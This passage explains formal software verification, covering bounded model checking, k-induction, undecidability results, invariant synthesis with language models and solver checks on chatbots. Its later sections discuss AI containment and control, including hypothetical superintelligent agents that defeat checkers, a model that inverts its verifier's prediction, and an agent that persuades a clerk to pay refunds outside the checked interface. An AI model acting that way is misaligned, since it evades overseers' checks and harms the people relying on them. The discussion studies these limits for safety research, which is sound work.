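Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced this method, bounded model checking, in 1999. They copied a system's step rule k times and gave the result to a SAT solver. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* names CBMC and ESBMC as leading tools that apply the method to software by copying the body of each loop a fixed number of times. If the body contains one "if", there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths through 20 copies, and each further copy doubles the number. A solver doesn't examine every path separately, but the computation required still keeps bounds low. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) says that engineers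 can often check only very small bounds and the resulting proofs inspire little trust.

### When a bound loses nothing

The simplest way to make a bounded check complete is to enforce the bound in the program. If the shop's code stops paying after twenty refunds in a day, the 20-step check covers every possible day, and the daily limit holds. CBMC can check automatically whether a bound is large enough by adding an assertion that no loop runs past it. The assertion holds with a bound of 24 for a loop over the hours of a day, but no bound is enough for a loop over a customer's orders unless something limits the number of orders.

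A small-model theorem can also justify a bound on the number of objects. For a query in EPR, a scope of one object per constant and existential variable is enough, as the previous section showed.

The corresponding idea for steps is a completeness threshold, a number of steps after which a longer check can't find anything new. Suppose the shop stores the day's total in an 8-bit variable, which wraps around to 0 after 255, and the rest of the system stays the same. The system then has 256 states. Five refunds of 50 dollars and one of 5 add up to 255, so six refunds are enough to get from any total to any other. The system's diameter, the smallest number of steps that is enough to get from any state to every state reachable from it, is therefore 6. A six-step check settles every property of the form "the stored total never has a forbidden value".

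Computing the diameter takes nested quantifiers, because the engineer has to ask whether every state reachable in seven steps is also reachable in six. A SAT solver can more easily find the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. The engineer asks for a run of k steps in which all the states differ, and raises k until the solver returns unsat. The recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter, since the shortest route between two states never repeats a state, but it can be far larger. In the 8-bit example it is 255, because refunds of one dollar pass through all 256 totals.

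According to *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, finding the smallest threshold is in general as hard as checking the unbounded system. If a system is safe, the smallest threshold is zero, because a check of zero steps gives the right answer. If it is unsafe, the smallest threshold is the length of the shortest violation. An algorithm that computed the threshold could therefore decide safety with one more bounded check, so no such algorithm exists for systems whose safety is undecidable.

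Thresholds exist for data sizes too. Take a loop that runs from i = 0 to i = s − 1 over an array of s entries and, by mistake, reads entry i + 1. The entries are numbered from 0, so the last read is one past the end. This error occurs at every size except zero, so checking s = 1 is enough to find it. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* derives suitable sizes from constraints on the positions that each part of a program reads. Its example program uses an array of size s and a list of length n. Fixing s at 2 misses no errors and makes it possible to check lists of up to 15 elements in about the same running time, but longer lists remain unchecked.

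In systems made of many identical parts, the bound is the number of parts. For example, refund clerks might sit in a circle and pass a single stamp from one to the next, each approving refunds only while holding it. The safety property is that two clerks never approve refunds at the same time. E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in 1995 that if a property of any two members holds in a ring of four, it holds in every larger ring of this kind. Four is the cutoff for such properties. The theorem requires that the stamp carry no information except who holds it, so it does not apply if the clerks can also write messages on the stamp. Ichiro Suzuki showed in 1988 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in message-passing rings of every size.

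### Turning a bounded check into a proof

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published a method in 2000, now known as k-induction, that extends a bounded check to runs of any length. It consists of two queries:

- **Base case:** can the system reach a violation in fewer than k steps from the start?
- **Step case:** can k safe states in a row, starting from any state at all, lead to a violation at the next step?

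If the solver returns unsat for both the base case and the step case, the system is safe forever. The base case rules out a violation before step k. A first violation at step k or later would have k safe states immediately before it, which the step case rules out.

Suppose the shop now enforces its daily limit by paying a refund only when the new total is at most 1,000. Then k = 1 is enough, because the day starts at 0 and, from any total up to 1,000, the guard keeps the next total within the limit. A property that passes with k = 1 is an inductive invariant.

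Other true properties need a larger k. The section on semi-decidability described a log that starts empty, grows by two entries with every refund and so never has exactly seven. With k = 1 the step case fails, because a length of 5 is safe and leads to 7. The log never has five entries, but the step case may start from unreachable states. With k = 2 the solver finds the counterexample 3, 5, 7, and with k = 3 it finds 1, 3, 5, 7. With k = 4 the sequence would have to start at −1, which is not a length, so the solver returns unsat. The base case covers the lengths 0, 2, 4 and 6, and together the two queries prove the property for any number of refunds.

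The method can fail on a safe system. If the shop also handles events that leave the log unchanged, such as a customer looking up an order, the sequence in the step case can stay at 5 for any number of steps before reaching 7, as in 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, so the step case fails for every k. Sheeran and colleagues dealt with this by requiring all the states in the sequence to be different. This is safe because the shortest route to a violation never repeats a state, and the method then works again with k = 4.

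With this condition, k-induction settles every safety question about a finite-state system, because k eventually exceeds the recurrence diameter. The necessary k may be large, such as k = 501 to prove that the log never has exactly 1,001 entries. If the state space is infinite, the method may never succeed. For example, if an engineer declares the length as an integer without requiring it to be non-negative, the model allows the sequence …, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7. This sequence has no repeated state and no beginning, so the step case fails for every k.

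The usual solution is to prove a helpful fact first. "The length is always even" passes with k = 1 and implies that the length is never 7 or 1,001. Tom Melham and Louis-Emile Ploix of Oxford and Alasdair Armstrong of Cambridge took this approach with CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor with built-in memory protection. To help the tool finish, they proved simple properties first and used those to prove more complex ones. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports that they proved the processor performs the same memory operations as its specification for any stream of instructions. lowRISC contrasts this with the more common bounded proofs, which search only a limited part of a system's evolution for counterexamples.

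### Rules that no finite company can follow

No scope is large enough for the seniority rules, because they have only infinite models. They require that no one is senior to themselves, that seniority is transitive and that every approver has a senior. Suppose an engineer checks whether these rules stop an approver from approving her own request. The solver returns unsat at every finite scope, so the check passes, but only because the rules cannot all hold for any finite number of approvers. A check for any other violation would pass for the same reason. Over an unlimited domain, the query is satisfiable. If the approvers are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with larger numbers senior to smaller ones, approver 0 can approve her own request without breaking a rule.

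Submitting the rules without the violation, at the same scope, exposes the vacuous pass, because the solver again returns unsat. This result doesn't tell the engineer whether to try a larger scope or fix the rules. Company rules that require twelve different auditors, one for each month, are contradictory at every scope up to eleven, but at twelve they become satisfiable and a real violation may appear. After ten failures in a row, an engineer can't tell from the solver's answers whether the rules are contradictory at every scope or only at small ones.

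Real companies have finitely many employees, so it is reasonable to ignore infinite models and ask whether every finite company that obeys the rules is safe. For the seniority rules, the answer is trivially yes. But no general proof method exists for questions of this kind. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can confirm all and only the statements that are true in all finite interpretations.

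His theorem follows from the halting problem because one can write formulas whose finite models are complete runs of a machine. For the five-line counter machine from the section on semi-decidability, the objects are the moments of its run, in order. The formula requires that the machine start at line 0 with both counters at zero, that each later moment follow from the one before by one step of the program, and that the machine be at the halting line at the last moment. The objects also serve as the counter values, with the first object standing for 0, the next for 1 and so on. There are always enough objects, because a counter grows by at most 1 per step.

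The machine halts after seven steps, so its formula has a model with eight objects. If a machine never halts, its formula has no finite model, so the negation of the formula is true in every finite interpretation. A program that could confirm every sentence that is true in all finite interpretations could therefore confirm that any non-halting machine never halts. Running this program alongside a simulation of the machine would solve the halting problem.

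In ordinary first-order logic, every safe rule set has a proof, but a proof search may run forever on an unsafe one. If only finite domains count, trying sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds any violation, but some safe rule sets have no proof in any given proof system. An ordinary first-order proof still establishes safety over finite domains, because it covers all domains.

A known maximum size makes the question decidable again, but checking up to that size can take a lot of computation. For a company that will never have more than 500 approvers, the seniority relation takes 250,000 true/false variables, and the rule that seniority is transitive has 125 million instances. Correcting the rules takes less computation. If the owner needs no senior approver, a company with one person obeys all three rules, and the solver finds the self-approval at a scope of one.

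### Do most errors show up in small cases?

Daniel Jackson developed Alloy, a language and tool for checking software designs, at MIT. An engineer states the rules of a design and a property it should satisfy, and Alloy uses a SAT solver to look for a counterexample within a bounded scope. Jackson justifies the bound by the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors in a design have a small counterexample. The hypothesis is a claim about the mistakes people make, and no theorem supports it.

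Even a small scope contains many cases. A binary relation on five objects can take 2^25 = 33,554,432 forms, far more than anyone would write tests for. With ten objects there are about 10^30. But the amount of checking at a given scope varies widely between designs. *REACH* (2021) counted the scenarios that Alloy generates for a set of designs. One design had 255 scenarios at size 1, 1,389 at size 2 and 2,127 at size 3, while another had 14 at size 5.

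In 2003, Darko Marinov, Alexandr Andoni and colleagues used Java data structures to test the small scope hypothesis, which holds that small inputs expose most errors. They planted small errors in the code and ran every input up to a given size. Small inputs exercised all of the code and exposed almost all of the errors. This result may not carry over to other systems, because operations on lists and trees handle most elements in the same way, so an error that occurs with a hundred elements tends to occur with three. The planted errors were also tiny edits, which may not resemble the errors a designer makes by misunderstanding the rules.

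In a 2014 study, Ding Yuan and colleagues sampled 198 failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase, and found that three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98 percent of them. That is good evidence for checking such systems with three machines. But the sample includes only failures that users had encountered and reported, and developers are likely to have more trouble diagnosing a failure that needs fifty machines.

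An engineer cannot use either study to determine whether a particular design has an error that appears only in larger cases. Small cases can miss errors that depend on a constant in the rules, because exposing one may take a case as large as the constant, as with the daily limit that takes 21 refunds to break. Both studies measured the share of errors that small cases reveal, which is a poor measure of security because an attacker can search for the rest.

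### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as a response to AI systems that easily find and exploit bugs. Proofs could guarantee that code is free of bugs, but they used to take experts years, which was too long for most projects.

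The work started from fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude, Anthropic's model, turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property of the compiled program and wrote a proof, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The result covers 239 fuzz-test entry points, each compiled as a single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, in a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

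This bound covers far more inputs than a solver could check case by case. Inputs just under 64 MB have about half a billion bits, so there are around 2^(500 million) of them. The proofs cover them all by general argument, which takes a lot of text. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

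Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET gives a reason for choosing 64 MB. Fixed memory requires some limit because a fuzz test receives its whole input as one block, but that doesn't explain the particular figure. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude found an error in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A proof with a much smaller limit, such as 10 MB, could have succeeded with that error still in the code. Another error could likewise appear only with inputs just above 64 MB.

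A user can close this gap by rejecting larger inputs before they reach the library. Other gaps are harder to close. OpenNET lists errors from multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks that the proofs don't cover. An application may also call functions in ways that no fuzz test does. In some cases Claude had to patch bugs before it could prove the property, so the guarantee applies only to the patched code, not to the copies already in use. Claude didn't find a proof for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the unproved specifications.

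OpenNET reports that, in another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the semantics of the standard interpreter, CPython. The team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters to compare their behaviour. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. These random tests are weaker evidence than a bounded check, which would cover every program up to some length.

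Raising a size limit helps only with errors in the part of the system that the proof covers. A separate proof, in Lean, covers an implementation of the zlib compression format for inputs under 1 GB. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing this program exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The proof does not cover the runtime, so extending it to inputs of any size would not have ruled out the overflow.

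## From one formula to a whole system

Most of the queries so far describe a single action or a fixed number of steps. A shop that runs for years needs to know that no sequence of refunds, however long, breaks its rule. An inductive invariant reduces this question to three ordinary solver queries.

### Three queries

As in the Paxos proof, the invariant must hold at the start, survive every step and imply the safety property. Let I be the candidate invariant, s a state of the system and s′ the state one step later. The solver checks three violation queries:

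- s is a starting state, and I is false in s
- I is true in s, the system can step from s to s′, and I is false in s′
- I is true in s, and s violates the safety property

If all three queries are unsatisfiable, I holds initially and after any number of steps, and so does the safety property. Each query mentions at most two states. Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016), in *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*, call the three conditions initiation, consecution and safety.

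Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a budget of 1,000 dollars. The system stores two whole numbers, spent, which starts at 0, and remaining, which starts at 1,000. A refund goes through if 0 ≤ amount ≤ remaining. The code then adds the amount to spent and subtracts it from remaining. The safety property is spent ≤ 1000.

This property is true, so an engineer might try it as its own invariant. The first and third queries are unsatisfiable at once. The second query is:

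- spent ≤ 1000
- 0 ≤ amount ≤ remaining
- spent′ = spent + amount
- remaining′ = remaining − amount
- spent′ > 1000

The solver returns sat, with spent = 1000, remaining = 50 and amount = 50, which brings spent′ to 1,050. The shop can never be in the first of these states, because a shop that has spent its whole budget has nothing remaining, but the query only requires that state to satisfy spent ≤ 1000. The property is true but not inductive, and the first state is called a "counterexample to induction". It shows that the candidate is too weak, not that the system is unsafe. Requiring several safe states in a row, as k-induction does, hardly helps, because the solver can choose a run that starts at spent = 990 and remaining = 60 and refunds one dollar at a time.

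The missing fact is the link between the two numbers. With the invariant "spent + remaining = 1000 and remaining ≥ 0", all three queries are unsatisfiable:

- At the start, 0 + 1000 = 1000 and 1000 ≥ 0.
- A refund adds to one number what it takes from the other, so the sum stays the same. Since amount ≤ remaining, the new value of remaining is at least 0.
- Since spent = 1000 − remaining and remaining ≥ 0, spent is at most 1000.

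Both the equation and remaining ≥ 0 are needed. Without remaining ≥ 0, the third query returns spent = 1050 and remaining = −50, and without the equation, nothing limits spent.

### Why no algorithm finds every invariant

A solver can check a candidate like this in milliseconds, but someone has to find it first. Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of states it can reach. But a solver needs an invariant written as a formula, and the language of formulas may be too weak to express one.

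Padon and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that starts at x = 1 and y = 2 and repeatedly adds y to x and then 1 to y. The property x > 0 always holds, and the inductive invariant "x > 0 and y > 0" proves it. No inductive invariant that mentions only x can prove it. Such a formula would have to allow x = 1 and would put no limit on y, so one step could make x negative.

The two-counter machines from the section on semi-decidability show that a gap of this kind is unavoidable. The property to verify is that a machine never reaches its halting line. Each step only adds or subtracts 1 or tests for zero, so all three queries are decidable when the candidate invariants are formulas of linear integer arithmetic. If every machine that never halts had an invariant in this language, a program could solve the halting problem by running the machine while testing every formula in turn. The halting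 problem is undecidable, so some machines never halt but have no such invariant. The argument works for any language whose formulas a program can list and check.

No algorithm can determine whether an invariant exists in linear integer arithmetic, as Sharon Shoham proved in 2018. A small construction shows why. It adds two variables to a two-counter machine: y, the number of steps taken so far, and x, the sum 1 + 2 + … + y. At any moment the system may stop the machine and undo the additions to x, latest first, by repeatedly subtracting y from x and then 1 from y until y is 0. The safety property is that x is 0 at the end of this reversal, which is true whether or not the machine halts.

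If the machine halts, the ledger has finitely many states, and a formula that lists them is an invariant. If the machine never halts, y can reach every number n, with x = 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. During the reversal, an invariant has to allow this value of x for each n and no other, because any other value would make the reversal end with x different from 0. The invariant would have to describe the curve x = y(y + 1)/2 exactly, which linear arithmetic can't do. An invariant therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can always determine whether there is one.

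Henry Rice published a more general result in 1953. If a property depends only on what programs do, not on how their code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof considers a program that runs forever and does nothing. Suppose this program has the property, as it does if the property is "never exceeds the budget", and let B be a program that lacks it. For any program p, we can write a new program that first runs p with no outside effect and then behaves like B. If p never stops, the new program does nothing and has the property. If p stops, the new program behaves like B and lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the do-nothing program lacks the property, the same construction works with a B that has it.

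Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a refund instruction. The theorem also doesn't determine which answers a program can confirm. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) settles this for three kinds of rule. If the rule is never to perform a forbidden operation, a program can confirm every violation by running the code, but it can't confirm every case of compliance. If the rule is that published output must not depend on a secret, or that every request must eventually get an answer, no program can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. Running the code can't settle the rule about requests because an unanswered request may be answered later, and a program that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one.

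### Where the search always ends

If the engineer restricts the form of the invariant enough, it can be decidable whether an invariant of that form exists, even when safety is undecidable. Padon and colleagues prove this for programs that manipulate linked lists, with invariants whose only quantifier is "for all".

Their algorithm relies on the fact that a "for all" statement that is false of a few list cells stays false when memory contains more cells. An invariant that excludes a state must therefore also exclude every larger state that contains it. The algorithm first excludes the states that violate the safety property, along with every larger state that contains one of them. It then excludes every state that can reach an excluded state in one step, and repeats the process. If it has to exclude a starting state, no invariant of this form exists. If it finds nothing more to exclude, the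 remaining states form an invariant. The algorithm always stops because Kruskal's tree theorem implies that in any infinite sequence of such states, some state contains an earlier one. It can still be extremely slow, since no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time.

This guarantee fails for slightly richer languages. If the invariant may also contain separate "there exists" statements, the three queries remain decidable but the search becomes undecidable. The same happens if the system has even one unrestricted two-place predicate, even when the invariants use only "for all". Padon and colleagues prove both results using counter machines.

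A definite "no" is useful to an engineer because it means that searching longer in the same language won't turn up an invariant. In the experience of Padon and colleagues, systems researchers were willing to change their programs if a tool clearly explained why it could find no invariant.

The search also always ends for the language of linear equations, which includes the equation in the budget example. In 1976, Michael Karr published a method that finds all the linear equations that hold throughout a program, provided that the program updates its variables by linear formulas and the method may ignore conditions such as amount ≤ remaining. For the budget, it starts with the single point spent = 0, remaining = 1000. A refund of one dollar leads to the point (1, 999), and the smallest set defined by linear equations that contains both points is the line spent + remaining = 1000. Further refunds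 lead only to points on this line, so the method stops. With n variables, the set can grow at most n times, from a point to a line to a plane and so on. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) gives one general theory that covers both this language and the algorithm by Padon and colleagues.

Proving that the budget is safe requires remaining ≥ 0 as well as the equation. David Monniaux proved in 2019 that if invariants may combine linear inequalities, it is again undecidable whether a suitable invariant exists.

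### Language models as a source of guesses

Because invariants are hard to find but easy to check, researchers have begun using language models to propose them. A wrong guess only wastes time, because the solver rejects any candidate that fails one of the three queries. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) combined reasoning models with an SMT solver and solved all 133 loop problems in Code2Inv. An earlier system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had solved 107.

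The models often propose invariants that are correct but too weak. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that counts j from 1 to m and, starting from a = 0, adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it on each pass. The claim is that a ends between −m and m. The model correctly proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but it left out j ≤ m + 1. The invariant therefore allowed j to be far above m after the loop, and the proof failed. Li and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, translated each step into a small formula and used the solver to find the false one, which was "j > m, so j = m + 1". Given this correction, the model added the missing bound. With GPT-4.1, their tool solved 445 of 460 C programs, as well as 47 of 50 that involve nonlinear arithmetic.

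Programs with several loops are harder because an inner loop's invariant has to support the proof of the outer loop. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *InvWeaver* that earlier tools failed even on bubble sort. These tools missed the condition that every entry to the left of the item being moved is at most as large as every entry to its right. The outer loop's proof fails without this condition, even though the inner loop itself doesn't need it. Wu and colleagues calculate what the outer proof requires and include it in the prompt for the inner loop. Their tool solved 72 of 82 programs with several loops, 32 more than the next best.

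These success rates include programs that a conventional tool can also solve. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much a model adds to UAutomizer, a leading verifier that finds its own invariants. GPT-5.2 proposed correct invariants for 710 of 866 programs. These helped solve 21 programs that UAutomizer couldn't solve alone with a limit of 60 seconds, but only one with a limit of 500 seconds. In a sample of 50 timeouts, only 7 invariants were wrong, but 19 repeated the property to prove. The gain was larger on a separate set of programs that UAutomizer can't solve in ten minutes, of which GPT-5.2 helped solve 24.

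The benefit of dividing the problem is clearer for distributed protocols. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 protocols, including a version of two-phase commit, in which a group of computers votes on whether to carry out a transaction. Part of that protocol's safety property is that a computer may abort only if an abort flag is set. This condition is not inductive, because the solver can start from an unreachable state in which one computer has received the signal to abort but the flag is not set.

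When Cao and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant, it made 44 attempts and ran out of time. Each attempt had 13 to 26 conditions, and a failed check did not show which one was wrong. They then used IC3, an algorithm that looks for one troublesome state at a time, and had the model propose conditions that exclude only that state. This produced an invariant in 171 seconds with two model calls. The model alone found invariants for 23 of the 29 protocols, and the combined method found them for all 29. The searches covered only instances with a few computers, so Cao and colleagues also proved in a proof assistant, mostly with AI agents, that each invariant holds for any number of computers.

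Labs have released much stronger models since these tests, so the method can probably solve more now. But better guesses can't help when a safe system has no invariant in the language the solver can check.

### The argument that no one can contain a superintelligence

Undecidability also appears in arguments about whether people could control an AI far more capable than they are. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, argue that computability theory makes a guarantee impossible. Their argument has these premises:

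1. A superintelligent machine is a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output.
2. R can simulate any program, and D can contain any program together with its input.
3. R's language has at least one operation that harms humans and finishes in finite time.
4. Containing the machine requires a control program that stops R whenever it would harm humans on input D and lets it run otherwise.

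Given any program T and input I, we can write a program that first runs T on I in isolation and then performs the harmful operation. This program harms people exactly when T halts on I. A control program that was right in every case would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

The deduction is valid. Premise 2 also makes it harder to avoid the conclusion by studying one particular machine, because predicting a fixed R that runs whatever program it finds in D is as hard as predicting programs in general. Premise 4 is much easier to question. It requires a check that is sound, complete and certain to finish, so the conclusion doesn't rule out a check that stops all harmful actions and some harmless ones too.

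Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) extend the argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that a "judge" function can already tell whether any single output is acceptable, and use Rice's theorem to show that even then, no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always produces acceptable outputs. To give an intuition, they describe a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

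Pérez-Acle uses a similar trick to construct a specific safe program that a given sound checker can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker can't issue that certificate, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. In tests with four checkers, each such program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the corresponding checker. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in individual cases, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces them. This limit applies to every sound verifier, however much computing power it has.

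The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a single method that predicts, for every algorithm, whether it will stop. Particular algorithms can still be predictable. For example, a loop over the 24 hours of a day will stop. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) therefore goes too far when it infers from the halting problem that computers are inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before running them.

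### Three replies

The most common reply is that real machines are finite. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so without outside input it must repeat a state within 2^m steps. A checker could in principle run it for that many steps and see whether it misbehaves.

For a hundred bits this already takes about 10^30 steps, and no shortcut works for every program. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly decides whether a program misbehaves within a time limit must run for roughly as long as that limit on some short programs. Melo and colleagues add that verifying one computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to verify it.

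Such hard cases may rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent performed the forbidden operation, and a 128-step test caught all of them. But a superintelligent adversary could deliberately design programs that defeat a checker.

A stronger reply is that a checker may reject whatever it can't prove safe. The Linux kernel has worked this way for years with eBPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel only if a verifier can show that they are safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof and the checker only has to confirm it. A program that contradicts its own checker has no proof, so it never runs.

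This policy also rejects infinitely many safe programs. Pérez-Acle therefore distinguishes the programs that a gate must admit from those that it may admit. A gate can work whenever some decidable set contains every program that it must admit and none that it must refuse. No such set exists if the gate must admit every safe program, but one is easy to define if the gate must admit only programs of one simple, recognisable form. Whether such a gate is practical depends on how many useful programs fit that form.

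Developers can also build systems so that a proof is possible from the start, a view Melo and colleagues take despite their impossibility result. If developers start with components that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build infinitely many systems with that property. If a model always halts, a program can run the judge function on each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee can disappear if the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end, but limiting the number of steps restores it.

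*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) points out that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of explicit rules over variables with finitely many values, because such a set is not an arbitrary program. In its tests, Z3 gave the right verdict on all 832 sets of clinical rules and care processes.

This reply also applies to the refund budget. The budget's proof covers any amount the agent requests, so it does not depend on how the agent chooses. A superintelligent agent could not overspend if it could only submit amounts to this code, even though no one could predict its requests.

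Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that formal verification works only for restricted programs, while a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. This is a claim about what makes an AI useful, and no theorem supports it. The claim matters most for agents whose effects don't all pass through a narrow interface. For example, an agent that also writes to customers could persuade a clerk to pay refunds by hand.

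*Containment Verification* (2026) verifies the software that carries out an agent's actions instead of the AI model that proposes them. The guarantee covers only properties of actions in a fixed format, their arguments and the system's recorded state. It holds for a mathematical description of the software, not for the running Python code, so the paper recommends combining it with a sandbox. The paper also warns of vacuous passes, where the situation the safety theorem describes can never arise and nothing monitors the real actions.

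### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general framework for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee requires three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment. It need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where feasible it should over-approximate them.
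- A safety specification states what the system must satisfy.
- A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

In the budget example, the world model is the starting state and the refund step, the specification is spent ≤ 1000, and the solver with its three queries is the verifier.

Undecidability doesn't refute this proposal, because the verifier may reject a system that it can't prove safe, and developers can design the system and its proof together. Critics instead see the world model and the specification as the obstacle.

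Suppose clerks at the shop can also pay refunds from the till without updating the system. All three queries are still unsatisfiable, but the shop can exceed its budget because the world model leaves out the till. If the engineer added till refunds of any size, the solver would find a violation, and the proof would fail until the shop limited what clerks can pay. This kind of repair works for money, but an agent that writes to people needs a world model that describes how they might react. Even with a faster solver, a model that allows every conceivable reaction would make the verifier reject almost every message, because almost any message could lead to harm, while a proof that assumes only likely reactions may not hold for real people.

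*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests having agents learn such models. As an agent interacts with its environment, it would refine a predictive model and build a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites research in which the simplified version's error can be measured, so a proof could include a margin for it.

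*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. A system can also fail through faulty observations, memory, planning, execution or updates. Accuracy is usually averaged over familiar situations, but a safety proof must also hold in rare ones. An agent that plans with a learned model may tend to choose plans whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good.

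The specification raises a separate problem. Melo and colleagues consider the judge function the main difficulty in their design, because someone has to define which outputs are acceptable. Pérez-Acle's proofs represent harm as one marked instruction, which the paper notes is not a model of harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that formulas translated from ordinary language into logic are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. The survey also cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

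These objections are weaker when the environment is software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI systems, for example to prove that an agent can operate only within approved systems or that access controls strictly limit what a process can read and write. Engineers wrote this infrastructure, so they can describe its behaviour far more exactly than human behaviour. The agenda acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk, but it predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs practical for many more components.

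## Solver checks on AI agents and chatbots

The refund budget was easy to protect because the agent could spend money only by submitting an amount to one short piece of code. Most companies start with a looser setup, in which a chatbot explains a policy written in ordinary language to customers and an agent handles requests through a dozen or so tools. Several teams now use SMT solvers to check such chatbots and agents. Someone first has to translate the policy into logic, and the designers have to decide which solver answers allow an action.

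### Checking what a chatbot tells customers

Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon cloud service, tests whether a chatbot's statement follows from a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how language models first translate the policy document into typed variables and rules. Each variable has a plain-English description and can be a whole number, a real number, a true/false value or one of a fixed list of options. The rules are formulas over these variables, such as "if isLowSeason then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee". One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The company's experts can then read the rules, run test questions and correct mistakes.

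When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into a claim and a set of premises, the facts of the customer's case. The solver then checks whether the rules and premises together entail the claim.

In one of the paper's examples, a park charges 50 dollars, or 37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off, but the park adds a 10-dollar processing fee to any discount. Visitors may cover up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar covered and come in packs of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 percent off. Tax adds 10 percent to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with 35.40 dollars wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot's answer is that 35.40 dollars is not enough.

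Without credits, the senior pays 22.50 dollars plus the 10-dollar fee, which comes to 35.75 dollars with tax, 35 cents too much. With credits, the admission fee is higher, at 38.125 dollars, but 15 credits cost 9 dollars and cover 15 dollars of it. The total is then 32.125 dollars, or about 35.34 with tax, which she can afford. The solver returns one case in which the senior gets in and one in which she doesn't, so the service does not approve the chatbot's answer. When An and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judge the same answer, both models accepted it.

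The formulas have no quantifiers, since policies written for people rarely contain complicated ones. They allow multiplication of integer variables, so no algorithm can decide all of them. The variables have no upper limit, but each check covers a single case, such as one visitor on one day. The formulas can express a rule about a customer's total refunds only if a variable already holds the total.

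### Seven findings and three translations

The service reports one of seven findings for each claim:

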